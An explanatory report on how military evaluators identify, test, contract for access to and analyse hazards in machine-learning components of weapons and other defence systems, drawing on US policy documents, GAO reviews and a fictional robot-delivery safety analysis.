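# Evaluating military systems that depend on machine learning: how evaluators find, rate, test and monitor AI-enabled functions

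## How military systems are evaluated and what machine learning changes

Test and evaluation determines whether a system meets its specification, does its job in the field and is safe enough to use before a military force depends on it. The system may be a missile, a radar, a logistics program or an uncrewed aircraft. Evaluators judge the system on the buyer's behalf, while operators use it on missions. The best-documented procedures are American, but other countries ask much the same questions through different offices and at different decision points.

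Evaluators developed their methods for hardware and for software whose rules programmers write. Many newer systems also contain machine-learning (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. An evaluator can read all of the code in such a component and still not know how it will respond to a new camera image.

### From requirement to use

A military service that wants to find mobile missile launchers from the air starts with a requirement to search a certain area, by day and night, with no more than a set number of false reports per flight. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), written by a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes the three formal decisions a large programme then goes through. Before Milestone A, officials compare possible solutions, and the programme must propose a test strategy. Passing it releases money and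 time to mature the technology. Milestone B formally establishes the programme. Contractors then do the detailed engineering to the specifications in their contracts, and most developmental testing happens in this phase. Milestone C allows production. Testers then give production units to ordinary military users, and the service declares the system operational, first in a limited way and later in full.

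Large here means more than $525 million for research, development and testing, or more than about $3 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. Faster routes exist for urgent needs, prototypes that are nearly ready, and software. Since March 2025, the software route has been preferred for all software development, including software in weapons.

Parts of this process are changing. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, replaced its joint process for setting requirements in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the department's acquisition university. The department's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025, prioritizes speed and calls for officials to accept more risk. The order of the steps has not changed so far. Someone states a need, a contractor builds to a specification, evaluators gather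 evidence, and an official decides whether to continue.

### Who evaluates, and what each evaluator decides

The contractor's own testers evaluate the system first and decide whether it is ready to hand over. They know the product best, but their employer wants it to pass.

Government developmental testers check whether the product meets its requirements, which engineers call verification. If the contract requires the aircraft to detect a launcher at eight kilometres in light rain, they test whether it does. Each service runs test centres for this work, and the testers report their findings to the engineers and to the officials who decide on production.

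A system can meet its specification and still be of little use, because the specification was wrong or the enemy has adapted. Independent operational testers look for this problem. Their work corresponds to validation, which means checking that the system does what its users need. US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic conditions, with typical military users. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) adds that the tested item must represent what will be produced or fielded, and that the test must include trained operators, realistic threats and the extremes of weather the system will meet. The testers report on effectiveness and on suitability, which is roughly whether a unit can use the system and keep it running. Where relevant, they also report on how well the system survives attack and how much damage it does.

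Safety certifiers ask the narrower question of whether a weapon is liable to kill its own crew or people nobody meant to attack, since even an effective weapon may do so. In the US Navy the certifier is the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), which its parent command, NAVSEA, calls the Navy's "independent authority" for weapon system and explosives safety. NOSSA's reviewers work out what could go wrong with each function of a weapon and judge how likely and how severe the result would be. A dedicated panel reviews software. Safety review runs alongside the rest of the sequence. Slides that NOSSA presented in 2005 list design reviews, developmental tests, operational tests, production and accidents among the events that trigger a review.

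An official called the milestone decision authority decides whether to buy the system, weighing these evaluators' reports against cost, schedule and military need. An evaluator's influence therefore depends a good deal on independence. Under the 2025 strategy, the Department of War is returning oversight of testing to the individual services for most programmes. It is also aligning certification staff with the executives who run groups of programmes, so that the staff "adequately prioritize rapid delivery". The stated aim is to stop specialists from holding up programmes over checklists, but a certifier who answers to the programme's leader may find it harder to refuse approval. It isn't clear how much the change will affect a body like NOSSA.

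*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many test methods from AI research suit defence programmes badly because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. A researcher studying why a model fails can inspect the model and its training data, but a government tester may have access to neither unless the contract provides for it.

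### Model, component, function and system

People use "the AI" to mean several different things, and a test result for one may provide little evidence about the others. The launcher-hunting aircraft illustrates how these things differ.

The model is a trained mathematical function that takes in the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each of a few labels, such as missile launcher, church steeple and hospital tower. These three objects come from *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021). The ML component is the model plus the software that makes it usable on board the aircraft. This software crops and rescales the camera image, and reports a launcher when the launcher score exceeds a threshold. The component often holds a compressed copy of the model, small enough for the aircraft's processor, and compression can change the outputs.

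The AI-enabled function is the job of identifying launchers. It includes the camera, the component, the display and the operator who accepts or rejects each report. The system is everything the service buys and uses, including the aircraft, its radio link, the ground station, any weapon and a trained crew. Official usage is looser. The glossary in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, defines the AI model itself as a component.

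A function can perform badly even when its model is good. If the display lags by ten seconds, the operator may confirm a launcher after it has driven away and a bus has taken its place. A mediocre model may also be tolerable where a person has the time and means to check every report. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module or a system may not correlate directly with operational performance. The manual therefore directs operational testers to evaluate models as integrated with the rest of the system.

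Accuracy figures make it easy to confuse the levels. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on one particular set of data. Nagy and Miller observe that ML tools often identify objects correctly about 90% of the time, which is fine for recommending shoes but much less so for choosing what to destroy. They are wrong to treat the remaining 10% as the likelihood that the weapon picks a hospital or a church, because the errors might be missed launchers, or steeples labelled as towers. The function's usefulness to the operator also depends on how common each object is. If the aircraft photographs a thousand towers and steeples for every launcher, and the component mistakes only 1% of them for launchers, the operator gets roughly ten false reports for each real one and may soon learn to ignore the function, even though the model's accuracy is respectable.

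### Training, test data and generalisation

To train the launcher model, a developer collects images, each labeled with the right answer. A program runs the images through the model, measures how wrong the scores are, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The developer then usually freezes the parameters and uses the model on new images, which is called inference.

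The evaluator cares about generalisation, meaning performance on inputs that were not in the training data. A model can do very well on its training images by relying on details that accompany the right answer only in those images, which engineers call overfitting. If most of the launcher photographs came from a desert range, sand in an image may help raise the launcher score, and the evaluator could not tell this from the training results.

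Evaluators guard against this by keeping data apart. The manual describes four sets:

- Training data, from which the developer builds the model.
- Validation data, drawn from the same population, which the developer uses to check progress and adjust the settings of the training process.
- Test data, which developers and testers share, for assessing the finished model.
- Independent test data, which testers withhold from the developer and which has no item in common with the other sets.

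An outside evaluator relies mostly on the last set, the independent one. A developer who can see the test images may tune the model to them, even without meaning to. The independent set should also reflect real operations and include conditions absent from training and some erroneous inputs.

Even a well-kept independent data set supports conclusions only about conditions like those it contains. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes between soundness and completeness. A data set is sound if every item is a legitimate example of what the system could receive, and complete if the items cover the whole range of possible inputs. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because rare events are expensive to photograph and evaluators cannot collect images of camouflage that an enemy has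 not yet developed. Simulated images can fill some gaps, but only if evaluators know the gaps exist.

When conditions change, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on new data. The National Academies point out that retraining produces a new version of the model, which evaluators must assess again, and that this cycle should continue for as long as the model is in use. The cycle is hard to fit into a test sequence designed to end once the production system has been shown to work.

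### Why reading the code does not settle the matter

If the launcher finder had no trained parts, it would use written rules. It might report a launcher when an object is between 10 and 16 metres long, has at least eight wheels and is warmer than the ground. A safety analyst could check a large fire engine against those conditions, see that the program would report it, and have someone add a rule. Large rule-based programs are hard to analyse and testers still have to run them, but an analyst can trace a requirement to a line of code and then to a behaviour. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) counts such programs as an older kind of AI and treats them as "just software".

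The source code of the trained version consists largely of instructions to multiply pixel values by stored numbers, called parameters, add up the results and repeat. Much the same code would run a model for sorting fruit, but with different parameters. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally don't correspond in any straightforward way to features such as wheels or lengths. Inspecting the code can still catch a memory fault or an image-scaling error, but it won't show whether the model will classify a certain hospital, photographed at dusk, as a launcher.

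The evaluator therefore has to infer behaviour from trials, which have limits that reading code does not. A component that fails once in a hundred uses has about a 5% chance of completing 300 randomly chosen trials without a failure. This assumes that the trials resemble real use.

ML also makes it harder to infer how a system will perform between the conditions tested. Testers of physical systems can usually assume that performance changes smoothly, so results at two altitudes are a fair guide to the altitudes in between. They also know where to expect exceptions, such as the abrupt change in an aircraft's behaviour near the speed of sound. With many ML models, a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output, and according to the Department of Defense guidebook, in most cases no theory predicts where this will happen. Standard statistical test designs therefore tend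 to make ML-enabled systems look more predictable than they are. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and actively searching for failures when measuring the worst case.

Some techniques examine the inside of a model. Mathematical methods can in some cases put a bound on a trained model's worst errors, and explanation tools sometimes show which parts of an image drove a decision. These techniques add useful evidence, but the account they give is much less complete than the line-by-line account an analyst can give of written rules.

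US military safety practice is to rate software by how much control it has over a hazard and how severe an accident could be, and to analyze the code itself for the most critical software. If a trained model performs a function in that category, evaluators can complete the code analysis and still not know whether the function is safe.

Bruce Nagy, a research engineer at the Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, and Scot Miller of the Naval Postgraduate School proposed a partial way round this for NOSSA in May 2021. They reason that a function's criticality depends partly on its autonomy, by which they mean that it runs without human intervention. If a person can watch the function, anticipate it and override it, the rating falls and the code check is no longer mandatory. Nagy and Miller looked for places where a person could do this by using interdependence analysis, a table from research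 on human–robot teamwork that sets out who performs each task and who can support the performer. They tried it on a fictional case in which robots carry packages to recipients. The model is exactly as likely to err after the rating falls as before, so any gain in safety depends on the operator's ability to catch the error. Nagy and Miller accept much of this. They call final approval "meaningless" when the user lacks the knowledge to judge what the algorithm has done, and their answer to whether the method solves the evaluation problem is "Not completely."

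### Language models and agents

Most of these methods assume a system like the launcher classifier, which has one job and a short list of possible outputs, so that a tester can count the wrong ones. A large language model produces text in reply to text. A request to summarise an intelligence report may have thousands of acceptable answers, and an unacceptable one may differ from them by a single invented place name. An agent, which is typically a language model connected to software tools, carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Each action changes the situation for the next, so a small early mistake can grow in a way that a test of single replies will miss.

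The range of uses is also harder to define. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, people often use generative models for purposes quite different from those their developers trained them for. Testers may then have to assess how well a model does the task in its specification and also establish which other tasks it is reliable for. As of February 2025, the guidebook described the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy".

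Official procedures for testing AI do not yet cover every kind of model. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks help practitioners meet them. The manual on operational testing of AI, which took effect in December 2024, concentrates on models trained from labelled examples. It expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with entries as late as July 2026, shows no amendment to the manual. A language model in a military system is still subject to the general duty to test systems under realistic conditions, but not to the AI-specific procedures.

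Meanwhile the department is moving ahead with the technology. It had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress. The cases GAO's auditors examined included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. Existing evaluation methods fit automatic target recognition reasonably well but are mostly a poor fit for agentic AI.

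## Securing access, contract terms and qualified evaluators

An evaluator can use a test method only if the government has bought the access it requires. The contract determines what information the vendor will share, and once it is signed, the vendor has little reason to share more. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing therefore encourages testers to help shape the contract, starting when officials first ask companies what they could supply. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, sum up the guidebook's advice on contracting as "you get what you pay for". A buyer outside the United States would need much the same access from a vendor.

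### What to secure before signing

Suppose the service buys its launcher-finding component from a company that considers the model a trade secret. The evaluator first needs a way to run the component on images chosen by the evaluator, using either a copy of the model or an interface that accepts images and returns scores. Without this access, the only evidence comes from flying the whole aircraft. If the crew then misses a launcher, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the camera, the model or the display was at fault. Flights also produce too few cases to estimate how often a rare error happens.

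Records of the training data should show where the images came from, who labelled them, which ones are synthetic and how the developer divided them between training and testing. Without these records, an evaluator can't rule out that the test images, or near copies of them, were in the training data, so a high score is weak evidence that the model generalises. The evaluator also can't tell which conditions are missing from the training data.

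The records also need to show which rare events the developer covered, since many military systems must work during such events. According to the guidebook, developers are especially likely to use synthetic images for rare events. This can make coverage hard to check, because a vendor may regard its synthetic data as valuable intellectual property and refuse to share it.

The government also needs to hold the independent test set itself, because otherwise the evaluator can't rule out that the developer tuned the model to the test. Some of the most useful images may be secret, and *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* notes that security rules may stop the department from sharing them with a developer. To test on those images, the evaluator needs a copy of the model on a government computer, since sending them to the company's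 server would disclose them to the company.

A version history records which parameters, training data, software and settings made up each version, and when each was in use. The evaluator can use it to see which results came from the same version. Suppose the component completes 300 trials without a failure, but the vendor replaced the model after the 200th. Only the last 100 trials apply to the current version. They are about as strong evidence that its failure rate is below 3% as 300 trials would have been that it is below 1%. Without a version history, the evaluator may not know that the model changed, and engineers may be unable to return the aircraft to an earlier version that worked.

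Logs should record the component's inputs and outputs, which version was running and what the operator did. Without them, investigators can't tell whether an accident involved a wrong score, a camera fault or an operator's mistake. Evaluators also can't check whether conditions in use still resemble those they tested. The guidebook compares such logs to an airliner's flight data recorder. Developers often remove diagnostic equipment before fielding because it adds weight and uses power and cooling. The guidebook suggests keeping it for ML components, and the contract is the place to request it because the equipment needs space in the aircraft.

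The last item is the right to retest after updates. Nobody can generally predict how much retraining will change a model's performance. Without this right, the evaluator can vouch only for a version that may no longer be in use.

Some of these terms already exist in draft. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) cites an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which recommends test data that the agency controls. The memorandum also supports contract terms on independent evaluation, returning to an earlier version, and the standard a new version must meet before deployment. It is government-wide guidance, not a rule written for weapons, so a weapons programme would be wise to put the terms in its own contract.

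A missing item doesn't always stop an evaluation, but it makes the work longer and the result weaker. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) contains checklists for a test lead and programme manager to complete before they write the test strategy. If the vendor has a documented procedure for swapping in a retrained model, an AI specialist reviews it. If not, testers ask the vendor to demonstrate retraining and redeployment during live testing. If nobody has defined the hardware's limits, testers run it until it fails. These fallbacks are sensible, but in September 2025 Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for projects to try them on.

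Vendors charge for access, and may charge far more than it costs to copy the files. The guidebook suggests that officials might ask for bids at several levels of access. Testers can then estimate how much time and money each level would save, so that officials can compare a cheap closed product that needs months of extra testing with a more expensive open one. Good contract terms may spread slowly between offices. In a separate review of AI purchasing, Department of Defense officials told GAO that department policy did not require them to collect lessons learned, which could include terms on data rights and testing.

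### Full, partial and query-only access

With query-only access, the evaluator submits images and receives answers, often from a computer that the vendor runs. This is enough to measure error rates on the government's own images and to do metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer. For example, tilting a photograph of a launcher by a few degrees should not change how the system classifies it, so if the classification changes, the testers have found a fault. Metamorphic testing does not require labelled images.

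Evaluators can also use LIME, a technique that makes many slightly altered copies of an image and fits a simple formula to the model's answers, to estimate which parts of the image mattered. LIME works best on numerical scores and is much less useful when the interface returns only "launcher" or "no launcher", so it is worth requiring in the contract that the interface return scores.

Query-only access has weaknesses that better test design can't remove. The vendor can change the model behind the interface without telling anyone, and can see every test image, so the test set is secret only until its first use. The model on the vendor's server may also differ from the compressed copy on the aircraft. Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*, add that good tests are hard to design when testers don't know what drives the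 model's performance.

One useful form of partial access gives the evaluator a summary of the training data and a locked copy of the model that returns scores and runs on the same type of processor as the aircraft uses. The evaluator can then test with secret images, repeat tests at will and be sure which version is running. The vendor does not have to reveal the model's parameters, but the evaluator still has to trust the vendor's account of the training data.

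Full access adds the parameters, the training data and the software that trained the model. Testers can then calculate directly how strongly each pixel affects a score, and search the training data for copies of their test images. They can retrain the model without one kind of input to see how much it relied on that input. They can also try mathematical proofs about the model's worst errors, since most such proofs need the parameters. Evaluators need skilled people and a lot of computing power for this work.

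*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard for outside evaluation of civilian AI in which open-ended querying is the minimum and access to a model's internals is the ideal. Query-only access may be adequate for a program that sorts maintenance requests. For a component that helps to choose targets, a locked local copy of the model and detailed training records seem a reasonable minimum, because without them an evaluator can't link the test results to the version the military will field.

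### Data, model and evaluation cards

Evaluators need much of this information in a form that they can check and compare. A common format is the card, a short structured document. MITRE's *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023), which the non-profit research organisation prepared for the Pentagon's developmental test office, describes three kinds:

- A data card comes from whoever owns or supplies the data. It gives the source, how people collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and the licences that apply.
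- A model card describes the model and its intended use and users. It also gives the owner, the training data, measures of performance and known limitations.
- An evaluation card sets out the methods and conditions for testing the model, and keeps a running record of the results.

For the launcher finder, the data card might show that nine-tenths of the images came from one desert range. The model card might give an accuracy of 94% and state that the model should not be used over snow. A tester reading both would want the evaluation card to include trials in forest and snow.

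MITRE places the cards in the acquisition strategy and the contract, well before formal testing. The programme lists them as documents the vendor must deliver, and work on them begins while officials are still settling requirements. Government testers review and verify the data and model cards throughout development. They update the evaluation card whenever either of those changes, and continue to maintain it after fielding. The 2024 slides by Pomales and colleagues give the same early timing and link the cards to agreed rights over the data and the model.

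This is advice to the test office, not official policy. According to the office's own guidebook, any well-governed AI project should have model and data cards, which help trace a model's behaviour back to its requirements and training data. However, the office's Department of Defense web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, states that formally approved policy on developmental testing of AI "is not yet available", so for now a programme that wants cards has to ask for them.

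A model card can also omit important limitations because it depends on what the vendor knows and thinks to include. For example, a vendor that never tested its model over snow may not think to mention snow. Evaluators can use model cards to decide what to test, but they still need enough access to check the vendor's claims.

### What the Software Acquisition Pathway asks for

Lugo and Davis examined whether the rules prompt a programme office to do all this. They studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, which the department now prefers for software, and focused on its planning phase, when a team writes its acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support strategies.

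They invented a programme to put through it, a targeting system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and runs in places with poor communications. For comparison, they put a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps. They followed both through five planning problems, using instructions and guidance in force in November 2025. For each problem, they coded the guidance for the targeting system as explicit, partial or absent. Explicit guidance contains a direct requirement, such as an assigned role or a trigger for a decision. Partial guidance is relevant but too vague to apply consistently. Absent means that there is no meaningful guidance at that point.

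The result was one Explicit, four Partial and no Absent.

| Planning problem | Code | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | How to document the origin of training data and the quality of labels, and what data the vendor must deliver for retraining |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, provided that the team finds and uses separate guidance on AI |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and software |
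| Support and updates | Partial | How to detect drift, meaning changes in the inputs or their meaning, and when to retrain or seek approval again |
| Human oversight | Partial | A fixed point at which someone checks that operators can supervise and override the system |

The single Explicit code is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on supplementary guidance from the department's AI office. A team that overlooks this guidance may plan tests as if the system were ordinary software. Good test planning also depends on resolving the problems coded Partial. An office could write an excellent test strategy and still sign a contract that gives its testers no training records and no way to tell one release from another.

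For the flight planner, Lugo and Davis found the existing guidance generally sufficient, which suggests that the gaps come from machine learning rather than from general vagueness in the rules. They propose a branch of the pathway for AI programmes, with required contents for each plan, including an annex on training and test data and a list of the events that should trigger retraining or a return to an earlier version.

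One of the two researchers did all the coding, so the codes are one person's judgement. That researcher was the only one with direct experience of defence acquisition. The programme was imaginary, and nobody checked whether real offices fill the gaps themselves. The list of principal documents leaves out the December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI and the February 2025 guidebook, which gives a good deal of advice on data rights. The study may therefore understate how much help is available. It still supports the narrower conclusion that a team has to gather this help from many places and much of it is optional.

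### Who is available to evaluate

Contract terms help little without people who know how to use them, and staffing is a weak point. The October 2026 GAO review, which reported the department's 378 AI uses, examined how well the department carries out its "Responsible AI" policy, which aims to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads this work and issues guidance, which the services and agencies put into practice.

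GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four answered that none of their project's requirements matched the principles of Responsible AI. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. Ten selected projects can't show how common these problems are among all 378 projects, but evaluators have little to test against when a project has no requirements that match those principles.

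Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the CDAO's Responsible AI staff had only three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026. The council where different parts of the department can work through shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an online account of the GAO review. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap.

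GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address its workforce needs. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar matters. Bot Mutiny reports that the department agreed with both recommendations to the CDAO. The department may still be slow to act on them. GAO had previously asked it for a timetable for defining and identifying its AI workforce. In August 2024 the department planned to assign job codes by September 2026, but by September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

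The office that oversees operational testing has also lost staff. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* explains that Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 and that the Senate must confirm its head. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated 27 May. He justified them by saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.

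The memo reduced the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office had employed 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The plan also removed contractors who supported the office, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported, so the office probably lost more expertise than the staff figures show. Hegseth put the saving at $300 million a year. He named Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the director's duties and oversee the reorganisation.

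The office was still in dispute more than a year later, when the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter in August 2026 about a GAO review of it. According to the letter, whenever the director sends Congress a classified or otherwise restricted report, the law requires the director to send an unclassified version at the same time. It isn't clear whether the office has regained any staff. Despite the cuts, the law still requires operational tests, but 46 people can examine fewer test plans than 94 could, and ML components need more examination than most. The department's decision to return oversight of most programmes to the services will reduce the office's workload but put some distance between the overseers and the programmes.

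### Separate or embedded evaluators

Distance from the programme is one part of independence. Adan and colleagues define an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the means of testing. They add that evaluators must be able to run the tests and keep repeating them over time. In the twelve civilian AI evaluation projects they studied in Africa, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computers, data or model access never achieved more than partial independence.

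The projects had little in common with weapons programmes, but the point probably applies to both. A government tester who has to run even a rigorous test plan on the vendor's server, by appointment, depends on the vendor despite working for a separate organisation.

The main argument for separate government evaluators is that their careers don't depend on the system passing. They can keep the test set hidden, choose conditions the developer would have avoided and report failures that programme staff would prefer to call minor. Congress evidently thought this independence important enough to create a separate office with a Senate-confirmed head. But separate evaluators tend to arrive late and know less about the system. If the launcher model has learned to rely on desert sand, they may discover it only when a production aircraft flies over a forest. By then, fixing the problem requires new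 data, retraining and another round of tests, and officials are under pressure to accept the system as it is.

A tester who works alongside the developers could notice the sand in the training images in the first month. According to the guidebook, a record of how a model performed during development can indicate how it will behave in untested conditions, which may reduce the testing needed later. Embedded testers can ask for logging equipment while the design still has room for it. Because developers retrain models repeatedly, a tester who follows each version is better placed to evaluate the system than a team that sees only the last one.

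But embedded testers may come to share the developers' assumptions. A tester who helped to choose the training images is less likely to notice what is missing from them, and may find it hard to fail the work of close colleagues. If embedded testers know what is in the hidden test set, their everyday advice will steer developers towards those images, even if nobody means to cheat.

The two arrangements can be combined if different people do each job. Embedded testers can examine the data, track versions and pass on what they learn. A separate team that doesn't answer to the programme's leader can hold the test set, choose the final trials and write the report. Both teams need people who understand machine learning, and the department is short of them. It may have to use both teams only for functions whose failure could kill someone, and rely on embedded testers for the rest.

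## Finding the functions that depend on machine learning and the hazards they create

Before evaluators can plan tests, they need to know which functions depend on ML and what accidents each function could contribute to. The contractor's description may not identify these functions correctly. Some companies call ordinary rule-based programs AI, and a navigation unit from an outside supplier may contain a trained model that the description omits.

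American safety engineers usually start with functional hazard analysis, in which they ask what could go wrong with each of a system's functions and how severe the result would be. This works for both learned and rule-based functions. It is less helpful for working out why a learned function might fail, or how functions that each work properly might together cause an accident.

### A delivery by two robots

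Nagy, who proposed interdependence analysis to NOSSA with Miller, also worked on this earlier step. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, written with Loren Edwards, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) tried out the Navy's safety analyses on a fictional system. They based the system's design on real Navy research projects, which they modified and combined. They wrote that no guidance then existed on analysing the safety of ML functions.

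The system consists of a mission planner, two identical pickup trucks and two identical robots. The planner chooses the robots and their routes. The trucks carry the robots part of the way, and the robots then walk, using GPS to follow the planner's waypoints. Each robot carries a package, and both must reach the same recipient at the same time. When a robot comes within a set distance of the recipient, a switch transfers navigation to an image-recognition component, which uses colour and infrared images to find the right person.

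The packages are hazardous and valuable, and delivering one to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap, the most severe class in US military safety practice. It may be raining, and the streets contain cars, other robots, would-be thieves and people who look much like the recipient from the side. The recipient leaves after receiving one package, so a robot that arrives late may find only strangers. The robots clearly resemble guided weapons. Many missiles also follow waypoints and then switch to a seeker, and the paper uses the same word for the robots' recognition function.

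Both the planner and the robots contain learned components:

| Learned component | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and logistic regression, two simple statistical classifiers | Planner | Choose which of several statistical models of the mission fits the situation |
| Random forest, a large set of decision trees | Planner | Estimates data missing from the chosen model |
| Convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition | Robot | Finds the recipient, steers towards them, and avoids obstacles and thieves |
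| Deep neural network for motion | Robot | Adjusts the robot's walk, and secures or releases the package |
| Reinforcement-learning network | Robot | Adjusts speed and direction so that both robots arrive together |

The planner also runs search and optimisation programs that pick the final robots and routes. These programs follow written procedures, however complicated, and Nagy and Miller do not count them as ML. But the programs take the random forest's estimates as inputs, so a bad estimate can still produce a bad route.

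The description has the recognition network working from side profiles in one place and from faces in another. A hood would defeat face recognition and a bulky coat might defeat profile recognition, so on a real programme the evaluator would have to settle this before going further. The example has no measured error rates because the components were unfinished in May 2021. It can illustrate how to do an analysis, but not how often such robots would fail.

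### Functional hazard analysis step by step

JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) sets out the procedure in nine steps. JS-SSA is a group of software safety authorities from the US armed services, and MIL-STD-882E is the Department of Defense's system safety standard. The analyst records the results in a worksheet with a row for each function and a column for most of the steps.

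The analyst first divides the system into parts and then lists everything each part does. The list should cover what the specification requires and anything else the part could do, since products, especially commercial ones, often have undocumented functions. These extra functions are very hard to identify in a trained network. The recognition network's specification covers one person, but the network may also respond to anyone in a similar jacket, and the analyst would have to run it to find out.

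In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each function could fail and writes down the consequences. For recognising the recipient, they might be:

- The function is unavailable. The robot reaches the delivery area, recognises nobody and stands in the street with a hazardous package.
- The function malfunctions. The robot takes a stranger for the recipient and hands over the package.
- The function works, but out of sequence. The robot releases the package and only then checks who is there.
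- The function works, but at the wrong time. The robot recognises the recipient just as they walk away.

The analyst then rates the severity of each consequence and gives the function the worst of those ratings. Most recognition failures might only waste a trip, but one is catastrophic, so the function is rated catastrophic. The fifth step is to pick out the safety-significant functions. JS-SSA calls a function safety-critical if its worst consequence is catastrophic or critical, and safety-related if that consequence is marginal or negligible.

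Next, the analyst assigns each safety-significant function to a subsystem and maps it to the part of the software that performs it. In conventional software, this mapping shows the analyst which code to read and how well the design separates dangerous functions from harmless ones. In the robots, one convolutional network finds the recipient, steers, and avoids obstacles and thieves, so all of these functions map to the same parameters. The analyst can't examine recognition separately, and a developer who retrains the network to avoid lamp posts may change how it recognises people.

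In the last two steps, the analyst determines how much scrutiny the function needs by combining severity with a rating of how much control the software has, and then writes requirements to reduce the risk. For example, the package might have to stay locked until the robot has stopped. The analyst repeats the exercise as the design matures.

Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gaps in this process when they used it to identify which ML functions were safety-significant. They reason that the severity of a failure and the software's degree of control are the same whether the function is learned or written by programmers. This seems right, because a hazardous package will harm a stranger either way. The process may still have gaps elsewhere, because the listing and mapping steps reveal little about a trained network.

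The standard behind the process is also due for revision. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a US Army briefing by Mutuel, lists AI among the subjects for a successor, MIL-STD-882F. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, still cites the existing version.

### Scoring whether a function is learned

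Nagy and Sivapragasam would add three columns to the worksheet. One records whether the function is an "AI Type". Because people disagree about what AI means, they define the term by how the developer built the algorithm. A function scores one point if the developer built it from approximations, such as simulations or synthetic data, rather than from an equation that accurately describes the physics. It scores another point if the developer built it from a sample of a larger population. Any function that scores 1 or 2 gets extra analysis.

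Three functions from the robot example show how the rule works:

- The switch that hands over navigation scores 0, assuming that it only compares the distance to the recipient with a fixed limit.
- Synchronising the robots' arrival scores at least 1. The network learns from a limited number of walks, which are a sample of all the streets, crowds and weather it could meet. If the developer trains it in a simulator, it scores 2.
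- Recognising the recipient scores 2. Most of the training images are synthetic, and even the real ones are a small sample of how the recipient might look.

For borderline cases, Nagy and Sivapragasam suggest asking whether another developer could produce different statistics under the same conditions. If so, the function earns the point for approximation. For the sampling point, the analyst can ask whether the training set contains every case that will ever occur. If it does, there is little reason to use ML, since a programmer could write down the answers.

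The rule is broad enough to give a point to a conventional range table that an engineer fitted to simulated shots, although most people would not call that AI. Such false alarms do little harm, because they only lead to a few more questions. Mistaking the score for a measure of risk would do more harm. A score of 2 does not make a function twice as dangerous as a score of 1, and a function that scores 0 can still cause an ML-related accident. For example, if the switch hands over too early, the recognition network will be steering at distances it was not trained for.

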